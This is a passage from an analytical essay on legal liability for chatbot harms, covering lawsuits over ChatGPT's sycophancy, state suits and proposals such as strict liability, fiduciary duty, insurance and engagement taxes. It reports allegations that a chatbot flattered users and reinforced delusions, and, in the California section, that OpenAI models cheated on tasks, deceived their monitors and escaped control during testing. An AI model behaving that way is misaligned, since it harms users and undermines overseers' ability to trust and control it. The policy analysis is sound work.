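Transcripts can make an individual case much stronger than this. Wan's parents allege that there was a day-by-day plan to reduce her dose, and that tests after her death found only one-fifth of the minimum therapeutic level of the drug. Experts can check both claims, but they would still disagree about whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. Cases involving a long-standing mental illness may have no comparable measurement.

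Lawsuits over a suicide face another legal problem, because people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide. The court in *Garcia* allowed the negligence claim because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. In California, four of the families argue that OpenAI broke a criminal law against deliberately encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety law can help prove negligence, but this law is difficult to apply to a company whose software wrote the messages, because the encouragement must be deliberate.

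The same conversations may raise different questions for different victims. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the state case over the death of Soelberg's mother. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Seeborg did not decide whether the model was defective.

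Product liability law may not cover harm that isn't physical. Mondaq cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a 2025 case in which a federal court rejected claims about an addictive gambling app because New York law required a physical injury. If courts follow that ruling, someone in New York who became dependent on a flattering chatbot and withdrew from her friends couldn't recover damages under product liability law.

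### What the social media cases mean for chatbots

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had caused a young woman serious psychological harm. Her case was about features such as infinite scrolling and beauty filters, and didn't depend on what other people had posted. Both companies said they would appeal (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, 2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her in January (Bloomberg Government, *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*, 2026).

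The verdict shows that a jury can blame a user's psychological harm on the way a company designed its software, even when she had many other influences in her life. This will probably encourage chatbot companies to settle. But the verdict doesn't bind the judges in the ChatGPT cases, and infinite scrolling is easier to separate from content than sycophancy is, because a platform can remove the scrolling without changing any posts, while making a chatbot less sycophantic changes its answers.

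In August 2026 the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected claims by Meta and TikTok that Section 230 made them immune to thousands of social media addiction lawsuits. The decision was unanimous, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). It allowed the trials to go ahead but didn't establish that Section 230 can never protect a platform's design. It also doesn't bind California's state courts, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending.

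Chatbot companies probably have a weaker defense under Section 230 than social media companies. The law protects a service that publishes someone else's material, but a chatbot's developer trained the model that writes the answers. The developer might still argue that an answer repeated information from another website or a delusion the user had supplied. That argument is least convincing when the complaint is that the model agreed with the user, because the agreement came from the model.

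The First Amendment may therefore matter more for chatbots. A law or court order that punished companies because their chatbots agreed with users about politics would raise obvious concerns. An order to stop training on thumbs-up ratings would raise fewer, because the company could still decide what its model should say about any subject. No appeals court is known to have ruled on that distinction for a chatbot.

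### Lawsuits by states

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to find a lawyer. Under state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, they also don't have to prove that any specific consumer was harmed, as The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. According to Quartz (2026), Florida alleges that ChatGPT makes users emotionally dependent by affirming whatever they say, which ultimately pressures them to buy subscriptions. This is somewhat plausible, because OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so people who were attached to the model had to pay to keep it. OpenAI could also have limited it to subscribers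 because running an old model costs money.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that similar consumer protection cases had won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many other AI products lacked, and that states should make rules for the whole industry.

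California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI trained models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The table compares the three groups of lawsuits, using details from PPC Land (2026), Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

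| Who sued | Main claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Damages, surrender of profits, court orders, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Eight states in October | Violations of consumer protection laws | Penalties and an end to allegedly misleading safety claims; some also want OpenAI to delete minors' data |
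| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

The consumer protection claims could change what OpenAI says about ChatGPT without changing how it trains the model. If a court finds only that the company exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI might be able to comply with the order by advertising more honestly. To change the reward signal used in training, a state would have to show that the training itself was unfair or dangerous, or negotiate limits on it in a settlement.

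The subpoena that 42 states sent OpenAI in June covers some of the evidence they would need, including the specifications of its models. The investigation may already have harmed the company, which had just filed confidentially to go public. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) notes that a company in this position has to tell investors about an investigation of this size.

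The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an inquiry can end in a lawsuit, a settlement or no action.

#### California's case over testing

California's lawsuit is different because it doesn't depend on anyone having used ChatGPT. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened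 its safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November.

The public nuisance claim would require the court to weigh the harm against the social value of what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI has a good argument that testing dangerous abilities is valuable, even without the usual safeguards. But California says it objects to unsafe testing, and a more secure test environment or an earlier halt would have preserved most of the value.

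Penalties may not give OpenAI much reason to change. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who received one. An order to surrender profits could also cost more, although the profit from a test is hard to estimate. Penalties would go to the government, so Hugging Face would have to seek compensation separately.

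## Proposals for who should pay

California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws much older than chatbots. Lawyers, economists and policy groups have proposed new rules. Some would move the loss to the developer, the deployer, the user or a common fund. Others would change the training signal. The proposals differ in how much they would raise the internalised share, the fraction of the harm borne by whoever chose the signal.

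### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and should therefore put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider". Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticises much of Calabresi's book but considers this a useful starting point.

Suppose a fault in a chatbot will cause losses of 100. The developer can prevent 80 of this by retraining the model at a cost of 20. The deployer can prevent 50 by testing the answers at a cost of 25. The user can check the answers herself, but this takes time worth 15 and prevents only 10.

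| Who bears the loss | What that party does | Cost of prevention | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrains the model | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Deployer | Tests the answers | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| User | Nothing, because checking costs more than it saves | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The user has the cheapest precaution, but the developer can bring the total cost down furthest, so Calabresi's test makes the developer liable.

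If bargaining were free, it might not matter whom the law held liable. A single user who bore the whole loss could offer the developer 50 to retrain the model, and both would be better off by 30. But Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on liability rules, note that bargaining before an accident is often too expensive. If a $1 million loss is spread over 100,000 users, each would lose $10. Retraining would cost $2 per user and leave each $8 better off, but the users would have to know about the fault in advance and find one another. Each could also refuse to pay and hope the others would, since retraining fixes the model for everyone. A stalking victim who has never used the chatbot would have no reason to join the negotiations.

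If the deployer were liable, it would need only one agreement, with the developer. It would gain by paying the developer up to 55 to retrain the model, which would bring the total cost back down to 40. But it would have to know that retraining would fix the problem, and be able to check that the developer had done it properly.

### Strict liability for developers

William Greenman sued the manufacturer of the Shopsmith, a combination power tool that had injured him. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963) held for the California Supreme Court that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone (CALI, *Strict Products Liability*). Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear the costs of these injuries instead of "injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves".

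He had explained his reasons in an earlier case about a Coca-Cola bottle, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public can't, and it can insure against them, whereas one injury may ruin the person who suffers it. This reasoning fits training signals well, because users are even less able to inspect a reward model than a power tool.

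Strict liability also affects whether a company offers a product at all. In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity is worth 100 to the company, proper precautions cost 80, and the activity causes harm of 30 even with those precautions. A company that is liable only for harm caused by its carelessness takes the precautions and keeps 20, though society loses 10. Under strict liability, the company would lose 10 by going ahead, so it would give up the activity. A developer would have to make the same calculation before selling a companion chatbot to lonely teenagers.

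In theory, this rule raises the internalised share to 100 percent, but only if every victim recovers the full loss. When few do, courts can multiply the damages. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if half the victims sue, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care. If one in 50 people with a $60 parking fine sued, each person who sued would have to receive $3,000. That would encourage many more people to sue, so the courts would have to keep lowering the multiple or the developer would pay too much.

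Developers can also object that they would stop answering useful questions, especially from people who pay nothing. This is a good reason to keep the requirement that a design be defective, which lets a court weigh a model's benefits against its harms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that liability without proof of fault remains a viable option for AI when nobody can identify who was at fault, although tort law has mostly developed in another direction.

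Courts may not accept even the milder rule. In the Los Angeles case that Meta and YouTube lost in March 2026, the judge had rejected the product liability claims because a social media platform isn't a tangible object, and the jury decided the case on negligence. SCOCAblog replies that California's courts invented product liability to deal with new technology, and that a platform's design is the same for every user even if the posts differ.

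#### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for the most advanced AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already makes people pay for harm they cause, however careful they are.

Some harms are too large for courts to compensate. A developer whose AI system killed a million people would go bankrupt, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases, based on how much worse the accident could have been.

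In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,100 deaths. At $10 million per life, a value American regulators use, the company should expect to pay $81 billion, divided among smaller cases. Weil says insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion, so the punitive damages could be too large to collect unless they were spread over many cases.

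*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution. It also doubts that companies could tell clearly from such damages which risks to reduce. Weil replies that even large jury errors are acceptable if awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

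In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that companies might prevent the small accidents that get them sued without doing much about the large ones, gaming liability as models game a reward signal. He would base punitive damages largely on whether preventing the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely, but that is very hard to estimate. For ordinary sycophancy, it would be simpler to multiply damages according to how many victims sue.

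### Negligence with safe harbours

Under a negligence rule with a safe harbour, the law would treat a developer that passed an approved audit as careful enough, so developers would know in advance how to avoid liability.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when few victims recover their losses. Suppose the developer in the first example expects to pay for only 22 percent of the harm. Under strict liability, retraining the model saves it 22 percent of the 80 in harm prevented, or 17.6, which is less than the cost of 20. Under negligence, it is liable only if it fails to retrain, so retraining saves it the entire expected bill of 22, which is more than the cost.

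Excusing developers who meet a safety standard works only if someone sets the right standard. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that companies will meet a lax standard but have no reason to do more. Suppose expected losses are 100, and an audit requires only a written safety policy that costs 1 and prevents losses of 5. The developer would write the policy, and victims would bear the remaining 95. American patients already face a version of this problem. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal approval has blocked most state lawsuits over the safety of medical devices that passed the strictest review, even when a device later proves dangerous.

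A better safe harbour would require auditors to examine the reward signal, and would not protect a company whose records showed that it knew about a fault. Even then, a developer that passed the audit would pay for none of the remaining harm, though a good standard could still reduce the total harm.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with scholars who want lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulators take over. He told AXRP that liability doesn't require a government to know which precautions make AI safe. He would also allow regulation, as long as following the rules didn't protect a company from lawsuits. Withholding that protection, known as a safe harbour, is more attractive than granting it while even developers disagree about which tests matter.

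Posner cites some good evidence that ordinary negligence law has reduced car accidents, partly by affecting insurance premiums. This may not carry over to AI training, because drivers know the rules of the road and a crash is much easier to notice than a bad reward signal.

### Liability for deployers

People harmed by a chatbot can often identify the company that deployed it more easily than the one that trained it. Jake Moffatt, for example, knew that he had dealt with Air Canada. A deployer also knows what its customers ask and can test the system on real cases.

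The argument for making deployers liable is strongest when they chose the faulty measure. An insurer that disciplines employees when patients stay longer than predicted can drop that target at almost no cost, whereas the developer of the prediction software may not know the target exists. Making the insurer liable would directly increase its share of the costs.

When a shop uses a chatbot trained on someone else's signal, holding the shop liable would increase the developer's share of the cost only if the shop could recover the money from the developer, which standard contracts make difficult. Weil describes a partial solution that most American states already use for other injuries. The victim can collect the full amount from any company that shares the blame, without having to work out who trained what, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. A legislature would also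 have to override any contract that made the shop pay the developer's part.

The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* makes a similar case for moving the cost of car accidents from drivers to manufacturers, even for cars that people drive themselves. It argues that drivers and courts can't judge the relevant costs and benefits well, and that medical insurers and taxpayers now pay much of the bill. Its argument is by analogy, and it gives no evidence that such a system would reduce accidents.

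### Leaving the loss with users

Sometimes the user can avoid the loss most easily. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for contesting a parking fine but the right one is printed on the notice, the recipient can check the answer in seconds. A developer that had to pay for every such mistake would be insuring users against losses they could have avoided by reading the notice.

Making developers pay whenever a conversation turns out badly could also limit users' freedom. Many adults knew that GPT-4o was flattering and wanted to keep it. To avoid paying, developers might make their products cold or stop them from discussing medicine and grief. People who can't afford a doctor or a therapist would lose the most.

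Full compensation can make victims careless too. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that under the simplest form of strict liability, the victim has no financial reason to take any care. Posner cites research suggesting that compensation for injured workers may have increased accidents for this reason, although the overall effect is unclear.

These arguments don't justify making users bear every loss. In the first example, checking cost more than it saved. A man whose delusions a chatbot has confirmed for months can't be expected to notice that it is flattering him, and his mother didn't choose the product.

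A better rule would make the developer pay unless the user had ignored an obvious and easy check. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that this can lead both developer and user to take the right amount of care, if the court sets the user's standard correctly. The rule is also less paternalistic than a ban, because the developer can still sell a warm chatbot if its benefits justify the cost of the harm. If the developer owed users nothing for their losses, its share of the cost would stay at its present level, which depends mostly on how many users cancel.

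### A duty of loyalty

A trustee who manages someone else's money must put that person's interests before her own. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe a similar duty to people who rely on an assistant over a long period. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, encourages users to rely on it, and knows things about it that they can't find out.

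The duty would avoid one of the hardest problems in the ChatGPT lawsuits, because a breach doesn't depend on harm. A trustee who invests her client's money in a venture she profits from breaks the duty even if the venture succeeds. A user would therefore have to prove only that the developer had let its own interests shape the assistant at her expense, not that flattery caused her breakdown.

According to Lange, training on evidence that an answer helped someone creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that help. Using them is mainly a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Training for retention or revenue creates a direct conflict of interest.

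To deal with this conflict, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that train and evaluate the model. Independent reviewers would check the training against users' interests, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions. Such a separation might have given the OpenAI staff who worried about ChatGPT's tone in April 2025 the authority to stop the launch. American regulators imposed a similar separation in 2003, when they made ten large investment banks keep their stock analysts apart from their deal-makers, because analysts had been recommending companies whose business the banks wanted.

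Engagement and training may be harder to separate in AI. A bank can stop paying its analysts for deals, but if the training data already reward whatever keeps users talking, physically separating the engagement team won't remove that incentive from the model. Lange acknowledges this and concludes that a company that can't separate the two must stop the conflicted activity.

Khan and Pozen criticized earlier proposals to impose a duty of loyalty on online platforms, arguing that it would conflict with the platforms' business model, be hard to enforce on a large scale and distract from stronger measures. Lange replies that his version covers only long-term relationships with AI assistants and would supplement regulation and competition policy. This reply answers the objection about distraction better than the other two.

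The duty would raise the internalised share only if courts enforced it with damages. But if courts made companies give up the profits from disloyal training, they could remove the incentive for such training without measuring the harm. Lange's version of the duty would still not cover people like Suzanne Adams, because developers would owe it only to users.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A bankrupt company can't pay its victims, even if it is legally liable. Compulsory insurance would pay them up to the limit of the policy. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil lists such insurance among his proposals, with the required coverage rising as models gain more dangerous abilities.

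A compensation fund could also help people who can't prove who was at fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that even strict liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A fund could pay without settling that question.

Whether a shared fund or insurance would change how developers train their models depends on how much each developer pays for the harm it causes. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to a fund, and one of them can prevent losses of 80 by spending 20 to retrain its model. Retraining would reduce its contribution by only 8, so it would lose money by doing so. If an insurer instead charged the developer for its own risk, retraining would reduce its premium by 80, and the developer would retrain. A fund with equal contributions can therefore compensate every victim while each developer pays for only a tenth of the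 harm it causes.

Insurers need information to set such premiums, and many have excluded AI from their policies because they lack it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a solution drawn from the nuclear industry. For the worst accidents, it would make the developer strictly liable, protect everyone else in the supply chain from lawsuits, and cap what the developer owes. A single liable company means less litigation, and a cap lets insurers know the most they could lose.

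One objection to the cap is that it would give the developer less reason to prevent losses above it. The paper's response is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. This is reasonable for a small company, but if an accident cost $50 billion and the cap was $10 billion, a developer that could have paid the full amount would pay only 20 percent.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer according to the danger it creates. According to the paper, this would lead to less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and show companies more clearly what to fix. However, officials would have to estimate the chance of catastrophes that have never happened, as juries would under Weil's proposal.

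### Changing the signal directly

#### Year-long comparisons

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that social media platforms keep some users on an older design for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. Platforms would have to publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them.

These holdout experiments could reveal gradual harm that ordinary A/B tests miss. Suppose a chatbot company makes ten changes in a year, and each raises the number of users who become dependent on the product by 2 percent. Each change looks harmless in its own test, but together they raise the number by 22 percent. A comparison with users who received none of the changes would show the full increase, if the company had enough people in the experiment and measured dependence as well as retention.

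Some users would have to keep a model that becomes outdated over the year, though the company should at least give them urgent safety fixes. The results would also arrive too late to prevent a failure like OpenAI's in April 2025, which became obvious within days.

Experience with social media suggests another limit. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) discusses experiments that changed some Facebook users' feeds for three months before the 2020 US election. What these users saw and did on the platform changed considerably, but their political attitudes did not. Three months may have been too short, and a year-long experiment would help with that. But an experiment on a small group, however long, may also miss effects that appear only when everybody's feed changes.

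Holdout experiments could indirectly raise a company's share of the costs by giving customers a reason to leave and injured users better evidence for a lawsuit, but the experiments themselves don't make the company pay for anything.

#### Disclosure

Moehring and colleagues would also make platforms publish the data and weights behind their recommendations, their measures of long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge their own product teams. The team metrics may be the most useful of these for chatbots, because outsiders can easily understand that a team is judged on whether it increases daily users by 5 percent. A weight of 0.3 on thumbs-up ratings is hard to interpret without knowing how the other signals work.

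Companies can object to publishing their metrics on the grounds that rivals would copy their methods and spammers would use the ranking weights to promote their posts. Spammers are a smaller problem for chatbots, and a regulator could see the most sensitive details in private. A company could also publish one target and informally reward staff for meeting another. This is harder to prevent, so an auditor would need to compare the published metrics with promotions and launch decisions.

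Disclosure would not increase the share of costs borne by those who cause them unless someone used the information. A business choosing between two models might use it, but few people will check how a model's training was weighted before asking it about a parking fine.

#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can look for faults that a company would prefer not to find. Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial ties to the developer, can access its training data and monitoring systems, and have the authority to publish their findings. METR had much less freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

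Developers are reasonably concerned about revealing trade secrets and publishing details that would help attackers. An evaluator could leave those details out, as long as the company didn't decide which ones to omit. Payment is harder to arrange. Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is dangerous, as it was in accounting. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by collecting a fee from all developers and assigning the evaluators itself.

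Evaluation alone doesn't transfer losses to the developer, but if a bad result could delay a launch, the developer would lose revenue before anyone was hurt. The prospect of that loss might influence its choice of training signal more than a lawsuit several years later would.

#### A tax on engagement

Economists often recommend taxing activities that harm others, such as pollution. Germano and colleagues apply this idea to social media platforms that rank news by popularity. In their model, each click on an article adds 1 to its score. If the reader also likes or shares the article, the score rises by a further $\eta$, a weight the platform chooses.

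Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one gets 80 clicks and 20 shares. If shares have a weight of 1, the moderate article leads by 105 to 100. If they have a weight of 2, the extreme article leads by 120 to 110. More people then see the extreme article, which brings it more clicks and shares and keeps it near the top.

The model assumes that people with extreme views share political news more often, which fits data from Facebook. Under this assumption, a higher weight increases engagement, but it also increases polarisation and draws readers towards less accurate news. A platform that cares only about engagement will therefore set the weight too high. The proposed tax charges it an amount $\tau$ for every like or share, so it maximises

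$$E(\eta) - \tau H(\eta)$$

where $E$ is total engagement and $H$ is the number of likes and shares. Because a higher weight produces more likes and shares, the tax makes it more expensive, and the platform chooses a lower one. Germano and colleagues stress that this is not a "sin tax" on users, since the platform pays it. The government also doesn't have to decide which articles are true, only count likes and shares.

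The tax would do harm where the assumption fails and people with moderate views share news as readily as everyone else, as may be true of sport and entertainment. In those cases a higher weight moves readers closer to the truth, so the model provides no case for a tax.

There is some evidence of the problem the tax is meant to address, but none that the tax would work, because no platform has had to pay it. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to interactions such as comments and shares. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues found that this contributed to more extreme views and more hostility between political camps. The surveys can't rule out other causes as well as a randomised experiment could, and the experiments before the 2020 election found no such effect on attitudes.

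Training a chatbot on users' reactions creates a similar problem, because a small group of people who click thumbs-up can change the answers that everyone receives. Developers could easily avoid a tax on thumbs-up ratings by training on some other sign of approval. A tax on messages would be harder to avoid, but it would also penalise a student who needed 50 messages to understand an equation. The best target would be the weight that a developer gives to approval in training, but the government could tax that weight only if it could see it.

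Such a tax could make up for missing liability. In the earlier model of a profit-seeking firm, a company that paid for one-third of the harm gave approval the maximum weight. A tax of about 67 per unit of weight would lower that weight to the best level for society. The company would pay even if no victim sued, but the victims would receive nothing unless the government gave them the revenue.

Schäfer and Schönenberger identify a further advantage of taxes. Under a liability rule, the company and the victim can't both bear the full loss, so one of them always has too little reason to limit risky activity. With a tax, the company pays the government while the victim still bears her loss, so both have a reason to be careful. This is efficient but hard on someone who has lost a relative. Weil suggests using taxes for harm spread thinly over many people and lawsuits for concentrated harm. On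 that basis, a tax would be better for flattery that slightly worsens millions of decisions, and liability for a death.
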